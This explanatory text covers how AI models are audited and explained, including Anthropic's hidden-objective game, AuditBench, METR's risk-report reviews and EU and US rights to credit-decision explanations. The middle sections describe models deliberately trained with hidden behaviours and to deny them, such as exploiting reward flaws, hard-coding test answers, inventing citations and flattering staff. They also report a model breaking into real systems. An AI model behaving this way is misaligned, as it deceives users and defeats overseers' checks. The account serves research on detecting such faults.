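Preparing records for an outsider can itself reveal a problem. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. In August 2026, while assembling transcripts for METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), these contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then extended its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

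Developers worry that wider access will leak trade secrets or the weights themselves. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal protections. An auditor could run her procedures remotely on the developer's computers and receive only the results, work in a secure room, or sign an agreement with penalties for disclosure. Casper and colleagues also criticise Google for telling the European Union in 2021, without evidence, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code. Source code is of limited use to an auditor because the training program does not contain the rules that a network learns, but this does not justify withholding the weights or the training data.

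### When outputs are enough

Cen and Alur reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They argue that black-box access is the minimum every auditor should have and that it balances the interests of developers and the public well.

Their main reason is that nobody can dispute where the evidence came from. If a bank's model rejects an application with one surname and accepts the same application with another, the bank can't reply that the auditor misread the network's internals. Evidence from training data or the model's internal concepts needs more interpretation. For example, a developer may have removed surnames from the data, but the model may still infer a person's background from their address.

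The auditor can reuse black-box tests after the bank retrains its model or replaces it with another kind, and can run them before launch on fictional applicants. The tests cost relatively little, so she can repeat them every month. She can also run them without the bank handing over its customers' data or its methods.

Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, which also helps to settle how much access the auditor needs. Suppose she sends a model 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 equally good ones from women, and it accepts 600 of the men and 540 of the women. If the model treated both groups alike, the typical size of a chance difference between the two acceptance rates (the standard error) would be

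√(0.57 × 0.43 × (1/1000 + 1/1000)) ≈ 0.022

where 0.57 is the overall acceptance rate. The actual gap of 0.06 is 2.7 times as large, and chance alone would produce a gap of this size less than 1% of the time. If she had sent only 100 applications from each group and found the same rates, the standard error would be 0.07. Chance would then produce such a gap about 39% of the time.

Cen and Alur point out that in an audit, as in a courtroom, someone has to bear the burden of proof. If the law presumes that the bank complies, the auditor with 200 applications has failed to prove her case. If the bank has to show that the gap is no more than, say, five percentage points, it has failed too, because the true gap could be anywhere from 8 points in favour of women to 20 points in favour of men. So thin evidence benefits whoever doesn't bear the burden, and a regulator that presumes compliance should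 make sure that auditors can run enough tests.

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors with black-box access have to guess which inputs are worth trying, so their results depend on those guesses. These auditors also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot declines a harmful request, they can't tell whether the network produced the refusal or a separate filter blocked its answer. This matters if another product uses the same network without the filter.

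Another objection is that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still be biased in how it reaches decisions. Suppose applicants from one ethnic group have higher incomes on average, but the model marks them down for their surnames. The two effects may cancel out, so the model accepts the same share of every group and an auditor who compares only acceptance rates finds nothing wrong. She could find the bias by changing the surnames and checking whether the decisions change, which also requires only black-box access. The example supports better tests more than access to the weights.

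Cen and Alur themselves accept that black-box access is not always sufficient. Auditors can't use it to establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and a person who wants to take legal action may need other evidence. Cen and Alur would also give auditors selected information, such as the probabilities behind each answer, but think that auditors often don't need access to the whole development process.

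The two papers are therefore compatible on the main point, which is that an auditor can use outputs to prove that a model has a fault but can rarely use them to prove that it has no serious ones. A few thousand well-chosen queries may be enough to check a claim about averages, such as equal acceptance rates. But no realistic number of queries can establish that a model will never do something disastrous, so the auditor also needs some reason to believe that the untested cases resemble the tested ones. Experiments are needed to determine whether white-box access can currently provide that reason.

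### The hidden-objective game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring system used in its training, whether or not the result was what a user wanted. The teams did not know how the researchers had trained the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective. Those three had access to the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

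This is some evidence that access matters, but only one team worked from the outside, and it may have failed for other reasons, such as less skill or bad luck. The game also can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the training data, because the successful teams had both. Nobody can repeat the game with the same people, because they now know the answer.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an investigation from scratch as often as the researchers like. They built 56 models for it to investigate from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and gave each one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model quietly favours Russia's geopolitical interests when it discusses policy. Another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and a third invents citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety.

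The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had behaved that way. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two methods of training against admission gave 56 models.

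The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), it had to submit ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent did 16 runs per model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

The best output-only tool gives the model the beginning of a text, outside the usual chat format, and has the model continue it. A second AI model writes many different beginnings. In a similar tool, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In another, the agent supplies the first words of the model's answer.

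| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing a text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplied first words, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Having the model write the user's message worked well for auditing the model that flatters Anthropic's staff. The model invented users who mentioned that they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of this model and 14 of 16 on another, while none of the tools that use the network's internals helped.

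There were five tools of that kind, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The table shows the change in the success rate, in percentage points, compared with chat alone:

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Weaker secrecy training | Stronger secrecy training |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
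| Conversations | less than 1 either way | −3.8 |

In some cases an internal tool made a large difference. One model expresses doubts about AI regulation when it discusses specific laws. By chatting with a version trained on documents, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which revealed concepts related to regulation and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8 runs, and with an activation oracle it succeeded in 14. But with two of the tools that use only the model's outputs, it succeeded in 15.

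### What the experiment establishes about access

An auditor with white-box access can also use every output-only tool, so the extra access can't reduce what she can learn. The agent did worse with some internal tools because it used them badly. When the researchers changed activations to make a model more honest, the model often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. In another case, a sparse autoencoder pointed to programming competitions, which was a good clue because the model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test answers. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

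Output-only tools had the same problem. When the agent could have a model continue a text but had no helper to write the beginnings, it did not use the tool at all in two thirds of the runs. The helper accounts for almost all of the difference between 35% and 58%, and both versions give the same access to the model. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of either kind of tool. Still, the result agrees with the CHIVE experiments, where reading activations did not help stronger agents predict a model's behaviour.

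The 58% is also less encouraging than it looks, because success depended on how the models were trained. Continuing a text worked best on models trained with documents, succeeding over 80% of the time, probably because the task resembles their training. On models trained with conversations and the stronger secrecy method, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points, and the average across all tools was 22.2%. Nobody knows which of these models a future system with a real hidden fault would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues add that a fault planted by a short period of extra training may be easier to find than one that develops gradually.

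Every model in the collection had a hidden fault, so the experiment doesn't measure false alarms. A real auditor has to decide whether a model has a fault at all, and a list of ten guesses, nine of which may be wrong, would not convince a court.

Casper and colleagues' case rests partly on kinds of access that AuditBench did not test. The agent could not train the models further and had no access to their training data. Searching that data would probably have revealed the planted behaviour within minutes. The agent also had only one extra tool at a time, so the experiment can't show what an auditor would gain by combining internal tools with the best output-only ones.

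Even some of the output-only tools need the developer's cooperation. A customer with an ordinary chat window can't remove the chat format or write the first words of the model's answer. If a law gave auditors black-box access without specifying what that includes, they might get only the chat window and a success rate of 35.5%.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outside reviewers of the most capable models often rely heavily on documents. Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and it has shown METR material that the public can't see. METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts for the first such review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

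An auditor can accept a developer's conclusion but reject the argument for it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The case relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to be good evidence, and that Anthropic's report had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model was not capable enough.

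Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe and widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent most kinds of catastrophic harm. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

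Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. They could check whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, but not whether the evidence was complete. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

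METR's best guess was that the risk from the models of July 2026 was indeed low, mainly because their capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. It considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and it was not confident that the methods behind the assessment would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

It matters which part of the argument an auditor accepts. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its model has dangerous aims at 10%, the chance that such a model could carry them out at 5%, and the chance that safeguards would then fail at 20%. (METR and Anthropic did not use these figures.) The overall risk is

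0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001

or 0.1%. An auditor who can confirm only the 5% has to allow for the worst in the other two, so she can say only that the risk is at most 5%. Her confidence also has a short life. If the next model is more capable, the 5% no longer applies, and she has no other confirmed figure to fall back on.

Anthropic's internal report contained examples that the company withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader who saw only the public report would have been too confident in the monitoring.

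Anthropic had by then announced wider access for outside evaluators, but Jurkovic and colleagues had begun their work under the old terms. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the new "embedded evaluators" would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training and question staff. The arrangement is voluntary. Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

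Wider access also makes an auditor's conclusions harder for readers to check. In November, METR published two documents based on extensive non-public data about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the other document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that there were redactions. But it also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers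 cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

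## Documentation and the duty to explain decisions

METR could review Anthropic's reasoning about risk because the company had written it down. Courts also rely on records. If a maintenance log shows that an airline never replaced a worn part, a judge can hold the airline responsible for a crash without understanding jet engines. Many people think AI can work this way too. A bank could answer for a credit model that nobody understands if its records show what data the developer used, what tests the model passed, who approved it and how the bank handled complaints.

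Records can be good evidence that an organisation was careless. The makers of the Therac-25 radiation machine tested its software too little, and their test records would have counted against them whatever caused the overdoses. But an organisation can follow every procedure and still use a harmful model. It also writes the records that may later be used against it, so they are weak evidence unless someone outside the organisation can check them.

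### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, modelled on those that manufacturers supply with electronic components. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators state why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled the data, which uses would be unsuitable and who maintains it. A datasheet for a bank's loan records should note that the bank has repayment data only for the applicants it accepted.

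A model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in the same year, lists a trained model's version, intended uses, training and test data, and test results. The results are broken down by characteristics such as age and sex, and by combinations of them. A system card covers a whole product, such as a chatbot's language model and the filters that block harmful answers. Developers of language models use system cards mainly to report how they tested for dangerous abilities and misuse, and what safeguards they added.

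### What the developer cannot write down

SCHUFA's table of points fully describes its public score. The developer of a neural network can describe the data, the training method and the test results, but not the rule the model follows, because nobody knows it.

A card's list of limitations has the same weakness. It can include failures that testers found and groups missing from the data, but not failures nobody has found. The pneumonia detector's developer could have honestly reported its high AUC on a card without mentioning the shortcut, although a datasheet with the pneumonia rate for each source would have given a clue to it. So documents can expose a fault their authors don't know about, but only if they happen to include the right details.

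Breaking down the results further soon runs out of data. Suppose a developer tests a credit model on 20,000 applicants and reports results for every combination of ten yes-or-no facts. That makes 1,024 groups with about 20 people in each. If the model makes no mistakes in one of these groups, the 95% upper bound on its error rate there is

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

A model card could have a thousand rows of perfect results, and the model could still be wrong about one person in seven in any given group. A developer who could read the rule the model follows would not need separate evidence for each group.

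### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Developers also leave out much of what they do know. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of an annual assessment, measures this for companies that build foundation models. These are large models, such as the ones behind chatbots, that can be adapted to many uses.

The Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four cover what went into the model (data, computing power, labour), 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond with corrections or new information, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

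| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | not scored | 32 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | not scored | 26 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | not scored | 14 |
| xAI | not scored | 14 |

The average Index score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, but much of this drop comes from changes in which companies were scored. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025. The companies that left had scored higher than these nine, and the four newcomers averaged only 21.5.

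The indicators also changed in 2025, when 55 were new, 36 were adapted from older ones, and only nine stayed the same. Some became stricter. For example, a company used to get a point for describing its model's abilities in terms as vague as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The six-point fall may therefore be partly due to stricter indicators.

How the researchers got their information also matters. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. The researchers compiled reports themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, and these scored on average about half as high as the reports companies wrote. Companies can include information in their own reports that outsiders could not find. A low score may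 therefore reflect unwillingness to submit a report as well as general secrecy, though declining to submit one is also a form of nondisclosure.

The best evidence of a real decline is that companies stopped disclosing information they had once shared. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Its GPT-4 system card explained how reviewers and automated tools enforced its usage rules, but the card for its later model o3 gave much less detail. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) also reports that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google released its Gemini 2.5 model card late. These cases show that some companies became more secretive, but not how much the industry as a whole did.

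Companies disclosed least about the size and make-up of their training data, earning 15% of the available points on average. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models, 26% for computing power and 29% for the models' impact, but 69% for their acceptable use rules. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Wan and colleagues note that many of these companies publish model cards or technical reports, but the documents generally leave this information out.

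Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of what their models can do, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers can't tell whether a model solved the problems or had already seen the answers.

Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing their training data. Google told them that disclosing details of its computing power could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. But IBM earned every point in the first group of indicators, so a company can disclose this information and stay in business. IBM sells mainly to other companies, which have more reason than consumers to ask about a model's training data.

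The Index counts disclosures without checking whether they are true, and it gives an organisation chart as much weight as a test for dangerous abilities. A developer can earn some points by admitting that it lacks the information and naming who has it. No indicator covers what rule the model follows, so a company could score 100 with a model that nobody understands. The closest indicator covers whether users can see the intermediate text a model writes before it answers, and that text often omits what influenced the answer.

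The 2025 edition was still current in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported its results. Wan and colleagues expect the next edition to show more disclosure about training data, because EU law now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of that data. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to do so for models released before August 2025.

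### Records under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, will require much of this documentation for uses it classifies as high-risk, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness. The developer, whom the Act calls the "provider", will have to prepare technical documentation that covers the system's general logic, what it is designed to optimise, the relevance of its parameters, its training data (with datasheets where relevant) and its test results.

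Opacity makes part of this list hard to complete. A developer can accurately describe the general logic as "a neural network trained to predict default", but the reader learns almost nothing from this. The rest of the list is more useful because developers know where their data came from and how they ran their tests.

The documentation is meant for regulators and the bodies that certify products, and the Act does not entitle the refused customer to see it. According to the 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex, the documentation must show that the system complies with the law and give regulators what they need to check this. Authorities that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain it through the market regulator if their work requires it. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form.

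High-risk systems must also be able to record events automatically, and developers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A bank keeps its logs with the other records that financial law requires. The general rule on logging does not list what each entry must contain. To reconstruct a loan refusal, the bank needs the application as the model received it, the exact version of the model and the output. It can then change one fact in the application and run the model again. It can't do this with only a log showing that the model returned "refuse" at 10:42. The bank also has to keep old versions of the model, because a lender that retrains every month may no longer have the version that refused the applicant.

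*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* criticised an early draft for using "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. The Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. This is closer to NIST's sense of interpretability than to a demand for interpretable models. For example, a bank can know that a score of 699 means "acceptable" without knowing how a network calculated it.

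None of these duties applies to credit models yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses affected. A system already in service on that date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A bank could therefore keep an old model outside the rules for years, unless monthly retraining counts as a significant design change.

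### Europe's rights to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't mention the model's logic. It applies even when a clerk makes the final decision, as long as the clerk relies on the output.

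The starting date of this right is unclear. Article 86 is outside the chapter that the amendment postponed, and under the dates in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, it has applied since 2 August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* likewise interprets the amendment as not changing the dates of duties it doesn't address. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies credit models as high-risk is in the postponed chapter. A bank could therefore argue that it owes nothing under Article 86 before December 2027.

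Under the Act's preamble, reproduced by Springlex, the right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one. Many refused borrowers already have such a right under EU law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made solely by automated means that significantly affect them. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were required to apply from 20 November 2026, also covers partly automated assessments. Consumers can ask the lender for human intervention and for an explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. Article 86 may therefore add little for consumer loans and matter more in areas such as hiring.

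In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

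The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations of Wachter and colleagues, which a lender can produce even for a model it doesn't understand. The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. A bank with an opaque network can truthfully report what would have changed the result, but it may not know enough to tell the customer which principles the network applied.

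The court also limited companies' ability to withhold information as a trade secret. A company that wants to do so must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't replace this case-by-case decision with a blanket exclusion for trade secrets. If the refusal in Baden-Württemberg was automated, the bank could not simply have told the customer that the relevant information was secret.

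A lender might reply that a clerk made the final decision, so these rules don't apply. The same court had limited that argument in 2023, in a case about the credit bureau SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score when it decides. The customer may then be able to ask the credit bureau for an explanation as well.

### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

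American law is older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so it isn't enough to say that she didn't meet the lender's internal standards or that her score was too low. Regulation B makes no exception for models that the lender can't understand.

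The official commentary on the rule says that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and that more than four are unlikely to help. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the customer. It can cite "recent enquiries" without saying how many would have been acceptable. The American customer therefore learns which factors mattered, whereas the customer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* may learn how much one of them would have had to change.

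For scoring systems, the commentary allows the lender to choose as reasons the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The lender may also use another method that gives substantially similar results.

Take the applicant from the SCHUFA example, who got no points on five criteria, and suppose that an American lender used the same table. The averages here are invented:

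| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of those who just passed | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent enquiries | 99 | 60 | 60 |
| Loans in the past year | 66 | 50 | 50 |
| Time left on the longest loan | 61 | 35 | 35 |
| Loans still open | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| Mortgage | 55 | 10 | 10 |

The lender would give the first four as its reasons. Having no mortgage lost her 55 points compared with a perfect score, but few of the people who just passed had one either, so the lender would not list it as a reason.

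### Would a feature attribution be enough?

If a model only adds up points, SHAP gives exactly the shortfalls in the last column when its comparison group is the people who narrowly passed. SHAP is therefore a natural way to extend the American method to models without a points table, but problems arise when a model combines facts.

The small credit model used earlier to compare explanation methods adds 10 points for a new loan, 20 for several enquiries and another 30 if an applicant has both. Our applicant has both and scores 60, and the lender refuses anyone with 30 or more. The people who only just passed have several enquiries but no new loan, so they score 20. Compared with them, SHAP attributes all 40 points of the difference to her loan, so the letter would mention only the loan.

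Suppose she is instead compared with all applicants, of whom 70% have neither a new loan nor enquiries, 10% have only a new loan, 15% have only enquiries and 5% have both. SHAP then attributes 23.5 points to the new loan and 29.5 to the enquiries, which makes the enquiries the main reason. Both comparison groups come from the official commentary, but the explanation based on the other group leaves the enquiries out. Without the enquiries she would have scored 10 and been approved, so a letter that doesn't mention them omits something the refusal depended on. A careful lender would also remove each fact in turn and check whether the decision changes.

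The table applies the rules to several possible letters. The first two rows are fairly certain, at least for the United States and the GDPR. The others are based on the wording of the rules, and a court might read it differently.

| What the bank writes | US credit law | GDPR, if the decision was automated | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reasons are a trade secret | No | No | Probably not |
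| Your score was too low | No | No | Probably not |
| You have three recent instalment loans and several recent enquiries | Yes, if these were the main factors | Probably not enough | Partly, since it omits the model's role |
| With no more than one recent enquiry, we would have accepted you | Only if no other main factor is missing | Probably | Partly, for the same reason |
| A list of facts with the points SHAP attributes to each | Yes, if the top items are the real main reasons | Probably not enough | Partly, for the same reason |

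The attribution falls short under the GDPR because, as the comparison of methods showed, she can't tell from a share of the score what a change would do. The list also describes the model's output without explaining the procedure that led to the refusal.

To satisfy all three laws, the bank could write that an automated score led to the refusal, say whether a clerk reviewed it, name the three instalment loans and the enquiries as the main reasons, and state what change would have led to acceptance. The bank could write this letter even for an opaque model, by rerunning the model with changed facts. But the letter would not show whether the model uses enquiries as a sign of financial trouble or as a proxy for something the law forbids it to use.

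### When the bank owes the reasons and the developer has the evidence

Suppose the bank bought its model from a software developer. The customer's contract is with the bank, and American credit law and Article 86 both make the bank responsible for the explanation. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that the developer doesn't answer requests from the people affected. The bank has the application and the score, but the developer has the weights, the training data and the full test results.

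The AI Act only partly closes this gap. Once the postponed duties apply, the developer will have to supply instructions for use that state the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, give information that helps to explain its output. "Where applicable" is open to dispute when the model is a network that nobody can explain. The full technical documentation still goes to the authorities instead of the bank.

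The 2026 amendment strengthens the duty to share evidence, but mainly for the benefit of companies that provide high-risk AI systems. A company that turns another developer's system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting a general-purpose chatbot to assess borrowers, becomes the new provider. The original developer must then give it technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the developer had clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its provider on what information and access they will give. A company that breaks either duty can be fined. Ordinary deployers gain no such rights, so a bank that builds its own credit tool from another company's model may have a stronger claim to the evidence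 than one that buys a finished tool.

Data protection law helps if the outside company is a credit bureau that calculates the score, as SCHUFA does. It helps less if the company sells software that the bank runs on its computers, because the bank, rather than the company, is then usually responsible for the data.

Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that organisations without information about a model's training or architecture rely on its observed performance and documented behaviour, which makes their own testing and monitoring more important. This evidence is enough for some explanations. A bank that can run the model as often as it likes can find out whether one fewer credit enquiry would have changed the result, and it can use its own past applicants as the comparison group for SHAP. But it can't find out whether the developer's training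 data contained few people like this customer, or whether the developer already knew that the model makes mistakes about them.

The bank can ask for much of this in the contract before it buys. It could require the developer to keep every version of the model, allow unlimited reruns of disputed decisions, report the make-up of the training data and disclose known failures. A large bank has the bargaining power to insist on these terms, but a small lender may have to accept the developer's standard ones. Neither can obtain the rule the network follows, because the developer doesn't have it.

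## Whether explanations lead people and organisations to trust the right systems

A bank that can't find out what rule its model follows still has to decide how much to rely on the model. Showing clerks an explanation with every score can make them more willing to follow the model without making them any better at noticing its mistakes.

### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it with questionnaires, for example by asking clerks to rate a system's reliability from 1 to 5. Reliance is behaviour, in this case whether the clerks follow the system's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that the two can diverge. People may have to use a system they distrust, or may trust one mainly because it agrees with them.

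Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. In 20 of them, participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. Researchers need the first decision because a person who makes the same mistake as the AI might have made it anyway. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, counted people as over-reliant whenever both they and the AI were wrong. By that measure, even participants who saw no AI suggestions were sometimes counted as over-reliant, though less often than everyone else.

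The informative cases are those where the person and the model disagree at first. If the question has only two answers, one of them must be right:

| Clerk's first decision | Model's advice | Clerk's final decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | She followed good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | She relied on the model too little |
| Right | Wrong | Right | She resisted bad advice |
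| Right | Wrong | Wrong | She relied on the model too much |

Recent studies calculate how often a person accepts good advice and how often they resist bad advice. Suppose a clerk disagrees with the model about 20 applications, and the model is right about 12 of them. She switches to its answer in 9 of those 12 cases and in 6 of the 8 where it is wrong, so she accepts 75% of the good advice and resists 25% of the bad. She is equally likely to switch whether the advice is good or bad, so she can't tell the difference. The two shares add up to 100% for anyone who switches equally often in both cases.

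If an explanation persuades her to switch 90% of the time, regardless of whether the model is right, the shares become 90% and 10%, which still add up to 100%. On average she is now right in 11.6 of the 20 cases instead of 11, but only because she defers more often to a model that is right more often than she is. Sixteen of the 22 studies measured the accuracy of final decisions, which can improve in this way without any improvement in judgement.

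### How much explanations improve decisions

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 33 experiments from 27 articles. The tasks differed, so Haag converted each result to a common unit:

standardised difference = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much accuracy typically varies from person to person. The third column of this table shows what each result would mean if the standard deviation were ten percentage points. The last column shows the share of the comparison group that the average person with explanations would outperform, assuming accuracy follows a bell curve.

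| AI with explanations, compared with | Standardised difference | Gain in points | Share outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.52 | 5.2 | 70% |
| AI without explanations, all studies | 0.09 | 0.9 | 54% |
| AI without explanations, low risk of bias | 0.05 | 0.5 | 52% |
| AI without explanations, some concerns about bias | 0.11 | 1.1 | 54% |
| AI without explanations, high risk of bias | 0.28 | 2.8 | 61% |

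The 0.52 is mostly evidence that AI advice helps, since the comparison group had no AI. Only the other rows isolate the effect of explanations. The overall figure of 0.09 is statistically significant, but the 0.05 from the soundest studies is not (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.14). The weakest studies found the largest benefit, and when Haag excluded them, the overall figure fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

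Effects this small also explain why individual experiments get different results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference *d*, an experiment needs roughly 16/*d*² people in each group. That is 64 people for a difference of 0.5, about 2,000 for 0.09 and 6,400 for 0.05. Very few experiments on explanations are that large, so many will miss a real effect of this size, and those that report a significant effect will tend to overestimate it.

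Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could be moderately helpful or moderately harmful.

All these experiments used classification tasks, in which people choose between set answers, such as approving or refusing a loan. They don't cover tasks such as setting an interest rate or ranking patients on a waiting list. Haag's measure leaves out how long decisions took, how tiring they were, and whether people learned anything that would help them later. It doesn't give more weight to more serious mistakes, so overlooking a cancer counts the same as a false alarm. An explanation that doesn't improve a clerk's accuracy may still be useful because the customer can use it to challenge a refusal.

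### Whether explanations raise trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and reported a "moderate" positive correlation between explainability and trust. The coefficient is about 0.19 or 0.20, depending on the calculation. Their own scale classes values from 0.1 to 0.3 as weak, and elsewhere in the paper they call the result weak or low. Squaring the coefficient shows that differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust.

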